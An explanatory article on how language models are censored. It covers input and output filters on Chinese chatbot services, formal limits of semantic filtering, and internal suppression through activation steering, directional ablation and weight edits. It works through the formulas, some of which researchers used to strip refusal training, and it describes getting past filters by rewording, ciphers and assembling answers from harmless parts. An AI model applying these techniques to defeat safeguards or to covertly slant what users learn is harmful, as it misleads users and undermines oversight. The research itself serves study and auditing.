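# Concept-level suppression as a method of censoring language models

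## What model censorship is and where it can be placed

A language model is censored when the people who train or run it restrict which subjects it will discuss or what it will assert about them. Most publicly known methods are refusals that developers train into the model or filters that they place around it. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it computes, suggests another method. Researchers can find the internal signal that accompanies a topic or a decision to refuse, and weaken or strengthen it. An operator might use the same tools to suppress an idea inside the model instead of blocking words in its output. It is much less clear whether this would work better than a filter, or whether anyone would notice.

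### One question, four outcomes

On June 4, 1989, the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. A user who asks a chatbot "What happened in China on June 4, 1989?" may never receive the model's answer. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, intercepted the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbot services. They found programs, separate from the models, that stopped sensitive questions on arrival. Other checks let the model write part or all of an answer and then replaced it with an error message.

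The model itself can also decline to answer. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied small models that imitate DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In an example on the paper's project page, one of these small models is given this same question, skips the reasoning and apologises that it cannot answer.

A third possibility is a slanted answer, a fluent reply that follows an approved account. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked four small models Chinese-language questions about Tiananmen and other sensitive subjects. Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never refused, and 94% of its answers used Communist Party framing. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was accurate 88% of the time on the same questions.

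Another possible outcome is that the model answers but no longer connects the words with the event. Frank saw this while trying to remove censorship from Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model. After the intervention, the model described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, another 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were incoherent and 1% were accurate. The damage was crude and wasn't caused by a censor, but it shows that a model can keep producing sentences about a forbidden event when it can no longer correctly identify the event.

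### Censorship or safety

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) uses the common definition of censorship, the suppression of content that someone deems objectionable, harmful or politically sensitive. It counts omissions and evasive answers as well as refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) defines censorship more narrowly, as the subset of refusals explained by political sensitivity. Refusals are easier to count, but the narrow definition leaves out selective framing and rewritten history, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. The wider definition fits suppression inside a model better, because a censor who works there can suppress content without making the model refuse.

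Neither definition clearly separates censorship from safety training. Developers teach a model to decline requests for bomb recipes by showing it examples of refusals and rewarding the replies they prefer, and the same procedure works just as well for teaching it to decline questions about forbidden anniversaries. Cyberey and Evans argue that both practices are meant to keep the model from producing what its trainer does not want. In their view, people call a restriction "censorship" when they find it undesirable, so the name depends on the observer's values.

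Safety training and political censorship can also have similar effects. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined what models withhold on the culturally sensitive questions that safety training targets. In 19 of 23 safety-trained models, the answers the models withheld were closer to human data than the ones they gave. The training had blocked knowledge without erasing it, and a political censor might accept the same result.

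Some tests give evidence about which of the two is at work. Yadav and colleagues reduced requests to the form "Can you answer questions about [topic]?" If a model still refuses, the topic triggered the refusal, since nothing harmful remains in the wording. Frank varied the tone of the questions and found that Chinese models refused plain factual questions about Tiananmen, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative phrasings. Both tests rely on refusals, so they can't detect a model that gives a slanted answer.

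The motive for a restriction is even harder to establish. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones, although the requests came from an address in Australia. Some refusals cited the user's safety, and some cited general policies that the same model did not apply to other leaders. The Board could not determine the cause, and it warns that a model's own explanation is not a reliable guide to it. It calls the pattern possible "censorship-by-proxy", which leaves open the possibility that nobody chose the restriction.

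### Tokens, hidden states and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers using the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state, also known as its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some newer models fill in several tokens at once, but they also have layers and hidden states. The model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next, while hidden states exist only during the computation.

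A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A concept direction is a direction in that space along which the presence of a topic or behaviour can be read or changed. It is usually calculated as the difference between two averages. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026), a method for suppressing concepts, uses the average hidden state from 700 texts about a topic such as football and the average from 700 texts about other things. Activation steering adds the direction to the model's hidden states, or subtracts it from them, while the model runs. Ablation removes only the part of a hidden state that lies along the direction.

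A direction found this way may not control the model's behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out two conditions for control: adding the direction should induce the behaviour, and ablating it should suppress the behaviour. Much of the work in the field assumes that a single direction will do both, which is not always true. In an ordinary model, someone also has to find a concept's direction before they can suppress the concept. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid some of this guesswork by building the directions in. They trained their model, Steerling-8B, with a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, and they describe suppressing one as "a simple edit".

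To check whether hidden states carry a concept, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input. High accuracy can be misleading. Frank's probe separated politically sensitive questions from neutral ones with 100% accuracy, but it did equally well at separating food from technology questions and at fitting randomly shuffled labels, because with 48 questions and 4,096 dimensions some dividing line always exists. Frank got stronger evidence by training the probe on five sensitive subjects and testing it on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer ranged from about 94% to 100% across eight models, compared with roughly 50% for shuffled labels. Even then, as Madsen and colleagues point out, a probe shows that hidden states contain the information but does not show whether the model uses it.

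All of this requires white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's internals. Anyone can have it with an open-weight model, because the files are free to download, run and alter. With a closed model, most people have only black-box access, which means they can send questions and get answers. A drawback of open weights, which Qiu and colleagues stress, is that restrictions in the file pass into every product built on it, often without the builder's knowledge.

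### Where a restriction can sit

The earliest place to censor a model is its training data, which state censorship can affect before the developer has decided anything. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use "censorship bias" for what a model learns from text that has already been through deletion and self-censorship. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, tested the effect of state media by giving Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on Chinese state-coordinated news. After only 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that after 64,000 documents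 it described China as democratic, where the original had called it an autocracy. Developers can also deliberately leave documents out of the training data. Ablove and colleagues doubt that anyone could exclude everything objectionable at the scale of modern training, and a model can always produce a forbidden claim by making something up.

The second place for censorship is later training, after a model has learned to predict text. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good replies, then reward the kinds of reply they want. They usually teach refusals at this stage, and they can teach slanted answers the same way. The result is trained censorship, meaning refusal or distortion on chosen subjects that is built into the weights.

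Censoring a model through its system prompt takes far less work. The system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. One sentence in it can forbid a subject, and deleting that sentence lifts the ban.

The operator can also change the model's hidden states at run time. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes conditional activation steering, which acts only when a prompt's hidden states match a chosen pattern. Cyberey and Evans imagine a vendor who adjusts the steering to the type of customer, with more refusal for children and more compliance for businesses. A vendor could use the same approach to censor the model only for users in one country, and users elsewhere would not encounter the censorship.

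Someone can make the change permanent by editing the model's weights so that its layers no longer output anything along the chosen direction. The edited model needs no extra code to run, and every copy includes the edit.

The last place to put censorship is an output filter, a program separate from the model that blocks requests. Despite its name, it may check the question as well as the answer. Ablove and colleagues argue that Chinese services rely on filters because trained refusals are too unreliable to satisfy strict legal controls.

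Operators rarely choose just one of these. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy called defence-in-depth, in which developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring so that one failure does less harm. A censor can layer restrictions for the same reason.

A downloaded copy of a model includes any restrictions that come from training data, later training or edited weights. The system prompt, run-time steering and output filter normally stay on the operator's servers, so a researcher looking for restrictions in the downloaded copy may be studying a less restricted model than the one the public uses.

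### Suppressing a topic and removing censorship

Topic suppression means intervening inside a model so that it no longer draws on or mentions a chosen subject. Decensoring means intervening on a censored model so that it gives answers it was trained to withhold. The two share many tools, and most published experiments on political subjects are decensoring experiments.

Fereidouni and colleagues provide a good example of topic suppression. They steered Gemma-3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, away from seven harmless, everyday concepts, including football, church and balloon. When they limited how much the steering could damage the model, the concepts appeared about half as often as before. That is a respectable result for a research method, but it would not be enough for a ministry that wanted to prevent any mention of an event.

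Cyberey and Evans decensored the model's answer to the June 4 question. They computed a direction for the model's tendency to skip its reasoning on sensitive subjects and steered against it. The model then reasoned at length and described students, tanks and casualties. The decensored answer was still partly wrong, because it said the protests began on June 4, when they had begun in April.

Success in decensoring is limited evidence about topic suppression. A critic needs to open only one path to the answer, while the censor has to close every path, including paraphrases, other languages and neighbouring facts from which a user could work out the answer. Decensoring also usually targets a learned habit of withholding, whereas thorough topic suppression has to target the knowledge itself. Frank's Pearl Harbor answers show how messy the results can be when an intervention affects both.

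### What would count as working, and who could tell

A censor would care first about coverage, the share of ways to reach a subject that the restriction blocks. Coverage can be surprisingly low. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that a model refused all eight questions about Tiananmen but only one of 112 on other political subjects, though its automated count missed some refusals. A censor would also care about precision, which is whether the restriction leaves everything else unaffected. Frank measured precision by pairing each sensitive event with a similar Western one, such as Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings, and checking that only the sensitive event drew a slanted answer.

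Suppressing a concept can also damage a model's other abilities, and stronger suppression removes more of the concept but does more damage. When Fereidouni and colleagues halved the presence of their target concepts, the average probability that Gemma assigned to correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 0.586 to 0.582.

Resistance to circumvention matters because users try to get around restrictions. The International AI Safety Report found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards around half the time when given ten attempts. Those safeguards were against misuse, but people with better reasons use the same sort of ingenuity against political restrictions. Finally, cost includes both setting up a method and running it. Activation steering needs no retraining and adds little computation per token, whereas a filter that uses a second language model can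 add expense and delay to every reply.

Censorship is harder for a user to detect than for an outside tester, because a user sees one conversation and has little to compare it with. A tester, even with only black-box access, can ask thousands of questions and compare topics, languages and countries, as the Oversight Board did on a small scale. But the tester has to measure more than refusals. Frank found that between Qwen3-8B and the Qwen3.5 models that followed it, refusals of sensitive Chinese-language questions fell from 25% to zero while slant rose to the top of the scale. A tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship had eased.

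Someone who has the weights can also train probes and steer hidden states to see what the model withholds, but this only reveals restrictions stored in the weights. An auditor inside the company could in principle also see the training data, the system prompt, the code that alters hidden states, the filter's rules, and any government request that led to the restrictions.

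## Filtering what a chatbot is asked and what it says

Outsiders have documented output filters better than any other kind of model censorship, partly because filters leave visible traces. That makes them a useful baseline for judging whether suppression inside a model would work better or be harder to detect.

### One question through a filtered service

Ablove and colleagues asked Alibaba's chatbot Qwen about mass surveillance in China and recorded what happened. The question passed the first check, which examines the user's text. The service then searched the web and retrieved pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review. As the model wrote its answer, the server sent it to the browser a few words at a time. The answer covered street cameras, a surveillance app in Xinjiang and the detention of Muslims there. Then the server sent an error, "data_inspection_failed",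 and the browser replaced the text with a warning about inappropriate content.

The user could read part of the answer because chatbots stream their replies, showing each piece as the model produces it. This complicates filtering. According to *SentGuard* (2026), a filter that runs after every token can step in early, but it has to run hundreds of times per answer and often has only part of a sentence to check. Waiting for the finished answer gives the filter the full context, but by then the user has read it. *SentGuard* proposes a check after every sentence, which falls between these extremes.

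The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter from Alibaba that checks a chatbot's answer token by token. The filter is free for anyone to use, and it shows what such a filter can do, but not necessarily what any particular chatbot uses. It is a small language model that processes the conversation alongside the chatbot. Classifiers attached to its last layer use its hidden states to rate the question, and then each new token of the answer, as safe, controversial or unsafe. They also assign a category, such as "Politically Sensitive Topics". To avoid false alarms over a single word, the filter flags an answer only after two bad tokens in a row.

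Alibaba's team tested how quickly the filter flags a problem, using 813 answers in which people had marked the first offending sentence. The first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, detection was slower, and the filter caught the problem within 128 tokens, or roughly a paragraph, in only about 67% of cases. A user may have read that much text before the filter flags it.

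*The answers that disappear* (2026), from the essay site AIthropology Lab, describes asking DeepSeek in Spanish, on 17 November 2026, whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek's visible reasoning listed 29 search results, began to summarise reports of closed accounts, and correctly noted that China's internet regulator had made "extreme feminism" a target of its clean-up campaigns. Moments later, a single line suggesting another topic replaced all of this text. Text vanished twice that night, in a test that put six questions to nine models in two languages, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders, describes a more abrupt case in which DeepSeek's whole list of Chinese Nobel laureates vanished when it reached the letters "Liu", the start of the dissident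 Liu Xiaobo's name.

### Five services, 240 questions

Ablove and colleagues investigated where in this sequence each service blocks. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to be sensitive, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into five chatbots, five times each, and opened a new chat for every question. The researchers then compared the intercepted traffic with what appeared on the screen.

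The researchers counted an input block when the service stopped before any search or answer, and an output block when at least part of an answer arrived first. Three services also blocked requests after a search but before the first word of a reply. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sent explicit error codes, and Qwen's also indicated the stage of the block. Baidu-Chat and Doubao sent no error codes, so the researchers relied on pop-ups suggesting a change of subject, stock sentences such as "Sorry, I can't answer your question", and whether an answer had begun.

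| Service (company) | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common stage | Sign of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 | Output (79% of its blocks) | Pop-up, or an answer cut short on screen |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | Output (53%) | "content-filter" error |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 | Output (62%) | "content_filter" error |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Input (74%) | "data_inspection_failed" error, with the stage |
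| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Input (89%) | Stock refusal with a pop-up |

All five companies have the same regulator, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. The study counted blocks, and a model that gives approved answers on its own needs fewer of them, so Doubao's lower count doesn't show that it is the freest of the five.

When four of the five services blocked a question at the input stage, they did so in all five runs. The fifth, Baidu-Chat, blocked almost nothing at this stage. The other four all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts. They also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing June 4. The researchers found the same consistency when they repeated the tests over public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so these filters also affect people outside China.

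Output checks were inconsistent. Answers to 349 questions were blocked at least once, counting a question once for each service that blocked it, but only 29 of those questions had their answers blocked in all five runs. Some inconsistency is expected, because a model words its answer differently each time and may leave out the offending part. The most reliable blocks came from questions whose answers can hardly avoid a sensitive name. For example, DeepSeek regularly deleted its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", which mentions Xi Jinping.

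The models' own trained censorship was no more consistent. A model that refused a question on its own did so in about three out of five runs. When the researchers asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post, it described a normal rotation of officials in one run. In the other four, it mentioned his dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair. Only the input check blocked questions reliably, but Ablove and colleagues eventually got a relevant answer to every blocked question by rewording it.

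The services have changed since March 2025, but they still filter. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, sent 200 prompts critical of China to Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. The company's servers rejected 55 of them with a content-filter error, separately from any refusal by the model.

### Errors in both directions

The simplest filter searches for forbidden words, and Chinese rules require services to keep libraries of them. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked on arrival contained a word or combination of words that triggered the block on its own. This suggests the input checks work much like the keyword lists that Chinese chat and search platforms have used for years.

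A keyword list misses anything its compilers did not think of. AIthropology Lab notes that when Weibo blocked a #MeToo hashtag in 2018, users switched to the Chinese words for "rice bunny", which sound like "me too". Censors can add each new nickname to the list, as they evidently did with "May 35th", but only after people have begun to use it.

Lists also block harmless text. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about company reports to models from several countries. The clothing company Ralph Lauren's annual report mentions in passing that protests in Hong Kong disrupted its business. Because of that phrase, the filters of two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot, rejected questions about Ralph Lauren's finances. No model from outside China refused any question in the test.

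A classifier, which judges a passage as a whole, should make fewer mistakes of this sort. DeepSeek may use one. Gazzetta, in *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords*, reports asking DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labour rights in November 2025. Answers about strikes could stay on the screen, while answers in favour of independent unions disappeared, and no single word explained the difference. The test was informal, with no published counts, and Gazzetta only inferred that a separate filter was responsible. This result need not conflict with the keyword finding, whose clearest evidence concerns questions, because a service could use a list for questions and a classifier for answers.

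One difficulty with classifiers is that they copy the judgement of whoever labels their data. Alibaba compared its filter with seven others on an in-house set of Chinese political prompts, using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses forbidden text or flags permitted text. The largest version of Alibaba's filter scored 89, while the others, built mainly for other harms, scored between 6 and 48. These scores measure agreement with Alibaba's labels. The published policy defines the political category as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, so what the filter should flag depends on who decides what is false.

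The operator also has to choose how cautious to be. Alibaba's filter has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which lets it pass. Switching from strict to loose lowered the score on political prompts from 89 to 72. On a translated set of ordinary chatbot conversations, the same switch raised the score from 68 to 79, because strict mode had flagged too much. An operator who wants better coverage of politics will tend to block more harmless conversation, unless they set a separate threshold for each category.

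A service that checks both the question and the answer also has to run the second model separately for each, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out. Alibaba's more accurate version reads whole texts, so checking a streamed answer every 32 tokens means rereading it from the beginning each time, and the amount of computation rises steeply with length. The token-by-token version avoids the rereading but is about two points less accurate. The need for speed limits what any filter can do. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that a filter has to accept or reject text after a quick, shallow analysis, while the model it guards can reason about the same text at length.

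### Can a filter on meaning be complete?

Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that nothing can eliminate them. They describe a filter as a function f and a set P of permitted texts. If a text x is in P, f returns it unchanged, so f(x) = x. Otherwise f(x) = x′, a permitted replacement such as an apology. A syntactic filter defines P by patterns, such as a list of words, while a semantic filter defines P by meaning. The paper's central results are about semantic filters.

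One of these results, Rice's theorem, concerns computer code. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so no filter can always tell whether code written by a model does something forbidden. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also has little bearing on a censor mainly concerned with prose about history and politics.

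The second result does cover prose, under three assumptions. The model must be able to apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as a cipher. The user may know how to reverse the transformation, but the choice of transformation is hidden from the filter. Finally, a forbidden text must still count as forbidden after encoding if the recipient can decode it.

Now suppose that the filter permits some text a and forbids some text b. Some reversible transformation turns b into a, so the filter cannot rule out that a is b in code. By the third assumption, it must then forbid a as well. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so a filter that meets the standard must permit everything or nothing.

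In 2023 the first assumption was hard to justify, because models made too many mistakes when following long instructions. Glukhov and colleagues expected models that can run code to satisfy it, and these are now common. The third assumption is more demanding, because it means treating every text that could conceivably hide a forbidden message as if it did, and real censors accept far less certainty.

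Glukhov and colleagues' other argument doesn't depend on ciphers, and it applies to syntactic filters as well. The parts of a forbidden text are usually harmless on their own. A date, a place and the name of an army unit are each unremarkable, even if together they describe a massacre. A user can collect such parts in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. The filter checks one text at a time, so it never checks the combination. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) develops this argument and concludes that defences strong enough to prevent this will make a model less useful to everyone else.

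The paper concedes that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. At the extreme, someone could assemble a forbidden sentence from single letters, but only if they already knew it. A company that wants to keep weapon designs secret has to worry about the most skilled user, but a government that wants most people never to hear of an event has much less to fear from the few who already know enough to reconstruct it. An incomplete filter may therefore be good enough for political censorship.

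Glukhov and colleagues leave open whether the argument also applies to suppression inside the model. They consider only filters on inputs and outputs, though they doubt that anyone could guarantee the reliability of methods based on a model's internal representations. The cipher proof doesn't directly apply, because it assumes that the model can produce the forbidden text and then encode it. If topic suppression really stopped the model from drawing on the subject, the model would have nothing to encode. If suppression only kept the model from stating what it knew openly, the knowledge would still be there and the problem would return. The argument from parts applies in both cases, because a model that no longer connects anything with June 4 might still describe the student movement and the careers of the generals involved.

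A newer result seems to favour methods that work inside the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no fast filter can recognise every harmful prompt. Their proof hides the request in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that takes at least a set amount of computing time to solve. The model has enough time to solve it, but the filter must run much faster and so cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. They prove a related result for output filters and conclude that safety cannot be achieved by working only from outside the model.

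The proof depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived. Even if the result is accepted in full, it shows only that filters outside a model will miss some of what they are meant to block, not that controls inside the model would be reliable.

### What a block leaves behind

When the services in Ablove and colleagues' study blocked an answer, they often sent most of it anyway. DeepSeek and Qwen sent, on average, nearly as much text before an output block as they did in a normal answer. Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. If the block came after a web search, the links had already reached the user's computer. Kimi's searches returned an average of 27 links.

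Most users will never inspect network traffic, but they may see an answer disappear, which is a strong hint that the service is hiding something. Other blocks are harder to recognize. DeepSeek's input blocks appeared on the screen as a plain apology, and Ablove and colleagues needed the traffic to distinguish them from refusals by the model. Doubao's stock refusal looked like an ordinary reply, apart from a brief pop-up.

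Error codes help testers distinguish the filter's effects from the model's. In *InfoOps Bench*, Kimi K3 complied with requests about China-critical claims 64 percentage points less often than with harmless ones. Without the codes, a tester might have attributed the entire gap to the model's training. Repeated testing can also expose changes in policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that questions OpenAI and DeepSeek models about more than 400 social issues at intervals. The system detected changes that the companies had not announced.

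The result can depend on how the tester reaches the model. In the financial test, Kimi K2.6 refused none of the questions sent through an intermediary company, although Moonshot's own service did filter. But when *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also tested models through an intermediary, questions to Qwen3 Max about Taiwan still produced server errors, which the paper attributes to filtering.

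An error code also doesn't show why something was blocked. Alibaba Cloud's *Content moderation* lists political content alongside pornography and advertising as material to check for. Another Alibaba Cloud guide shows a request for a plan to rob a bank returning the error "DataInspectionFailed", essentially the same code that Qwen sent for the answer about mass surveillance. Many users will not see the code at all. Qianwen's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* advises developers to catch these errors and not show the raw messages to end users. Someone using an app built on the model may see only a polite sentence written by the app's developer.

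The traces may also fade as filters improve. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a filter that estimates how an unfinished answer will continue and stops it before it reaches the forbidden part, so less text would appear and then vanish. Ablove and colleagues caution that the leaks they used may not last.

A tester who loses these traces can still compare a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, with the hosted service. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell trained behaviour from filtering in closed models. For both kinds of model, the operator keeps the list of forbidden subjects and any record of who asked for each subject to be banned.

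## Suppressing a concept inside the model

Suppressing a concept inside the model changes the calculation that produces an answer, so no text has to be deleted from the user's screen. The simplest form requires a few hundred example prompts and basic arithmetic.

### Finding a direction and removing it

Suppose an operator wants a model to stop discussing a particular strike. The operator writes prompts about the strike and matches each one with a prompt of similar length and form about something else. The matching matters because the method picks up every consistent difference between the two sets. If the strike prompts are all questions and the others are all commands, the direction it finds will partly represent questions rather than the strike.

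The operator then runs both sets through the model, records the hidden states at one layer, averages them within each set and subtracts one average from the other. Dividing the difference by its length gives v, a direction of length 1. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to refusal in 13 open-weight chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a difference for every layer and for several token positions just after the user's text, then tested all the candidates on a second set of prompts. They kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, with the least other effect on the model.

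Once the operator has v, ablation changes each hidden state h as the model runs:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

The dot product h·v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It measures how far h extends along v. The strength α sets how much of that to take away.

This example uses three numbers, though a real hidden state has thousands. Let h = (2, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8. At α = 1 the operator subtracts 2.8v, which is (1.68, 0, 2.24), and gets h′ = (0.32, 1, −0.24). The dot product of h′ and v is 0.32 × 0.6 − 0.24 × 0.8 = 0, so h′ has no component along v. The middle number of h stays at 1 because the middle number of v is 0.

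The amount left along v is (1 − α) times the original. At α = 0.5, half the signal remains. At α = 2, h′ = (−1.36, 1, −2.48) and its dot product with v is −2.8, which is as strong as the original signal but has the opposite sign. Any α above 1 therefore reverses the signal instead of erasing it, and a probe could still pick out the strike prompts because they would be on the other side of zero. The effect on the model depends on what the reversed direction represents. The opposite of refusal is something like eager compliance, but it is hard to say what the opposite of a strike would be.

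Activation steering adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of v, whatever the hidden state contains. Subtracting 2.8v from the example gives the same result as ablation. But a hidden state with no strike in it, such as (4, 1, −3), has a dot product of 0 with v. Ablation leaves it unchanged, while subtracting 2.8v turns it into (2.32, 1, −5.24) and gives it a strong reversed signal. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided form of ablation in training its directions. This form removes the part along v only when that part is positive, so hidden states that already point away from the concept stay the same.

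Zero may also be the wrong target. If hidden states on ordinary prompts average 1.5 along v, a hidden state at exactly 0 is unusual. Cyberey and Evans instead measure from the average hidden state on prompts where a model wavers between refusing and answering. When they moved hidden states to that neutral point and added nothing more, models refused harmful requests about half the time. Arditi and colleagues set the part along v to zero at every layer, and refusal nearly disappeared in many models. Both experiments weakened safety refusals and did not test hiding a topic, but they show that removing a signal can have quite different effects depending on which value counts as its absence.

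### Writing the change into the weights

Arditi and colleagues showed that a single edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as ablation at run time. Each layer adds its results to the hidden state through matrices of weights. For each such matrix W, the edit is

W′ = W − vvᵀW

which treats every column of W as if it were a hidden state and ablates it at α = 1. The same edit applies to the table that supplies each token's starting numbers, so the part along v is zero at the beginning and stays zero.

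The 2024 paper presented this as a way to break safety training. A censor could apply the same formula to a topic's direction and publish the edited model. The restriction would then act in every conversation, because the edit does not depend on the user or context.

The edit did little harm to the models' other abilities. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. But this edit removed the direction for refusal, which few test questions call for. The direction for a political event may overlap with much ordinary history and geography, so removing it could cause errors like that of Frank's model, which described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen.

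Another result from Arditi and colleagues suggests that removing one direction may not be enough to suppress a concept. After the edit, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 4.4% when it had its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The edit had removed the model's trained tendency to refuse, but the model could still follow a written instruction to refuse. Similarly, a model edited by a censor might lose its usual way of reaching a subject but still reach it in another way.

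### Acting only when the topic comes up

An operator might prefer to strengthen refusal rather than change the topic's own direction, since a direction for refusal is fairly easy to find. Used alone, this method can block even harmless requests unrelated to the topic. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

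In eight models, Cyberey and Evans removed each hidden state's existing component along the refusal direction, then added a fixed amount of refusal, scaled to the strongest refusals they had seen. The average probability of refusing 300 harmless everyday instructions rose from between 0.01 and 0.03 to between 0.47 and 1.00, and it reached at least 0.98 in five of the models. This is strong evidence that an operator can restrict a model from inside, but the restriction was not specific to any topic.

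They found something similar when they added the direction for skipping reasoning to one of their small DeepSeek imitations. The model became more likely to end its reasoning before writing any. They measured only this first step of the reply, so the result isn't evidence that the answers became more slanted.

Conditional activation steering makes the effect topical. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two directions, a condition vector c for the subject and a behaviour vector v for the response. The rule is

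h′ = h + f·α·v

where f is 1 if h is similar enough to its own projection onto c, and 0 otherwise. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between them. In the worked example, if c is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then h = (2, 1, 2) has length 3 and its similarity is 2.8 / 3, or about 0.93. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would add the refusal vector. The unrelated hidden state (4, 1, −3) has a similarity of 0 and would pass untouched.

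An operator can combine several conditions, so that a model refuses if a prompt concerns either hate speech or adult content. An operator can also reverse the rule, so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions. None of the paper's rules concerns politics, but the formula doesn't depend on the subject. The vector v also doesn't have to be a direction for refusal. If an operator found a direction for a slanted way of answering, the same rule could apply it whenever a prompt met the condition.

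The method needs little preparation. To find the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or an agreement, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. An operator has to do this only once per model. Each new subject needs its own example prompts and an automated search for the best layer and threshold. Lee and colleagues report that most of their experiments take under an hour to repeat. The weights don't change, so deleting the extra code restores the original model.

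Conditional steering depends on the condition firing at the right time. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that conditional steering reduced several models' accuracy on two sets of maths problems to 0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to do them. A more careful choice of threshold might have avoided this, but it is the same kind of error as a keyword filter rejecting questions about Ralph Lauren's finances.

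The condition can also fail to trigger when it should. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal, the published version of the method checks only the user's prompt, to save computation. If a harmless question about a general's career leads to June 1989 halfway through the answer, the method won't detect it.

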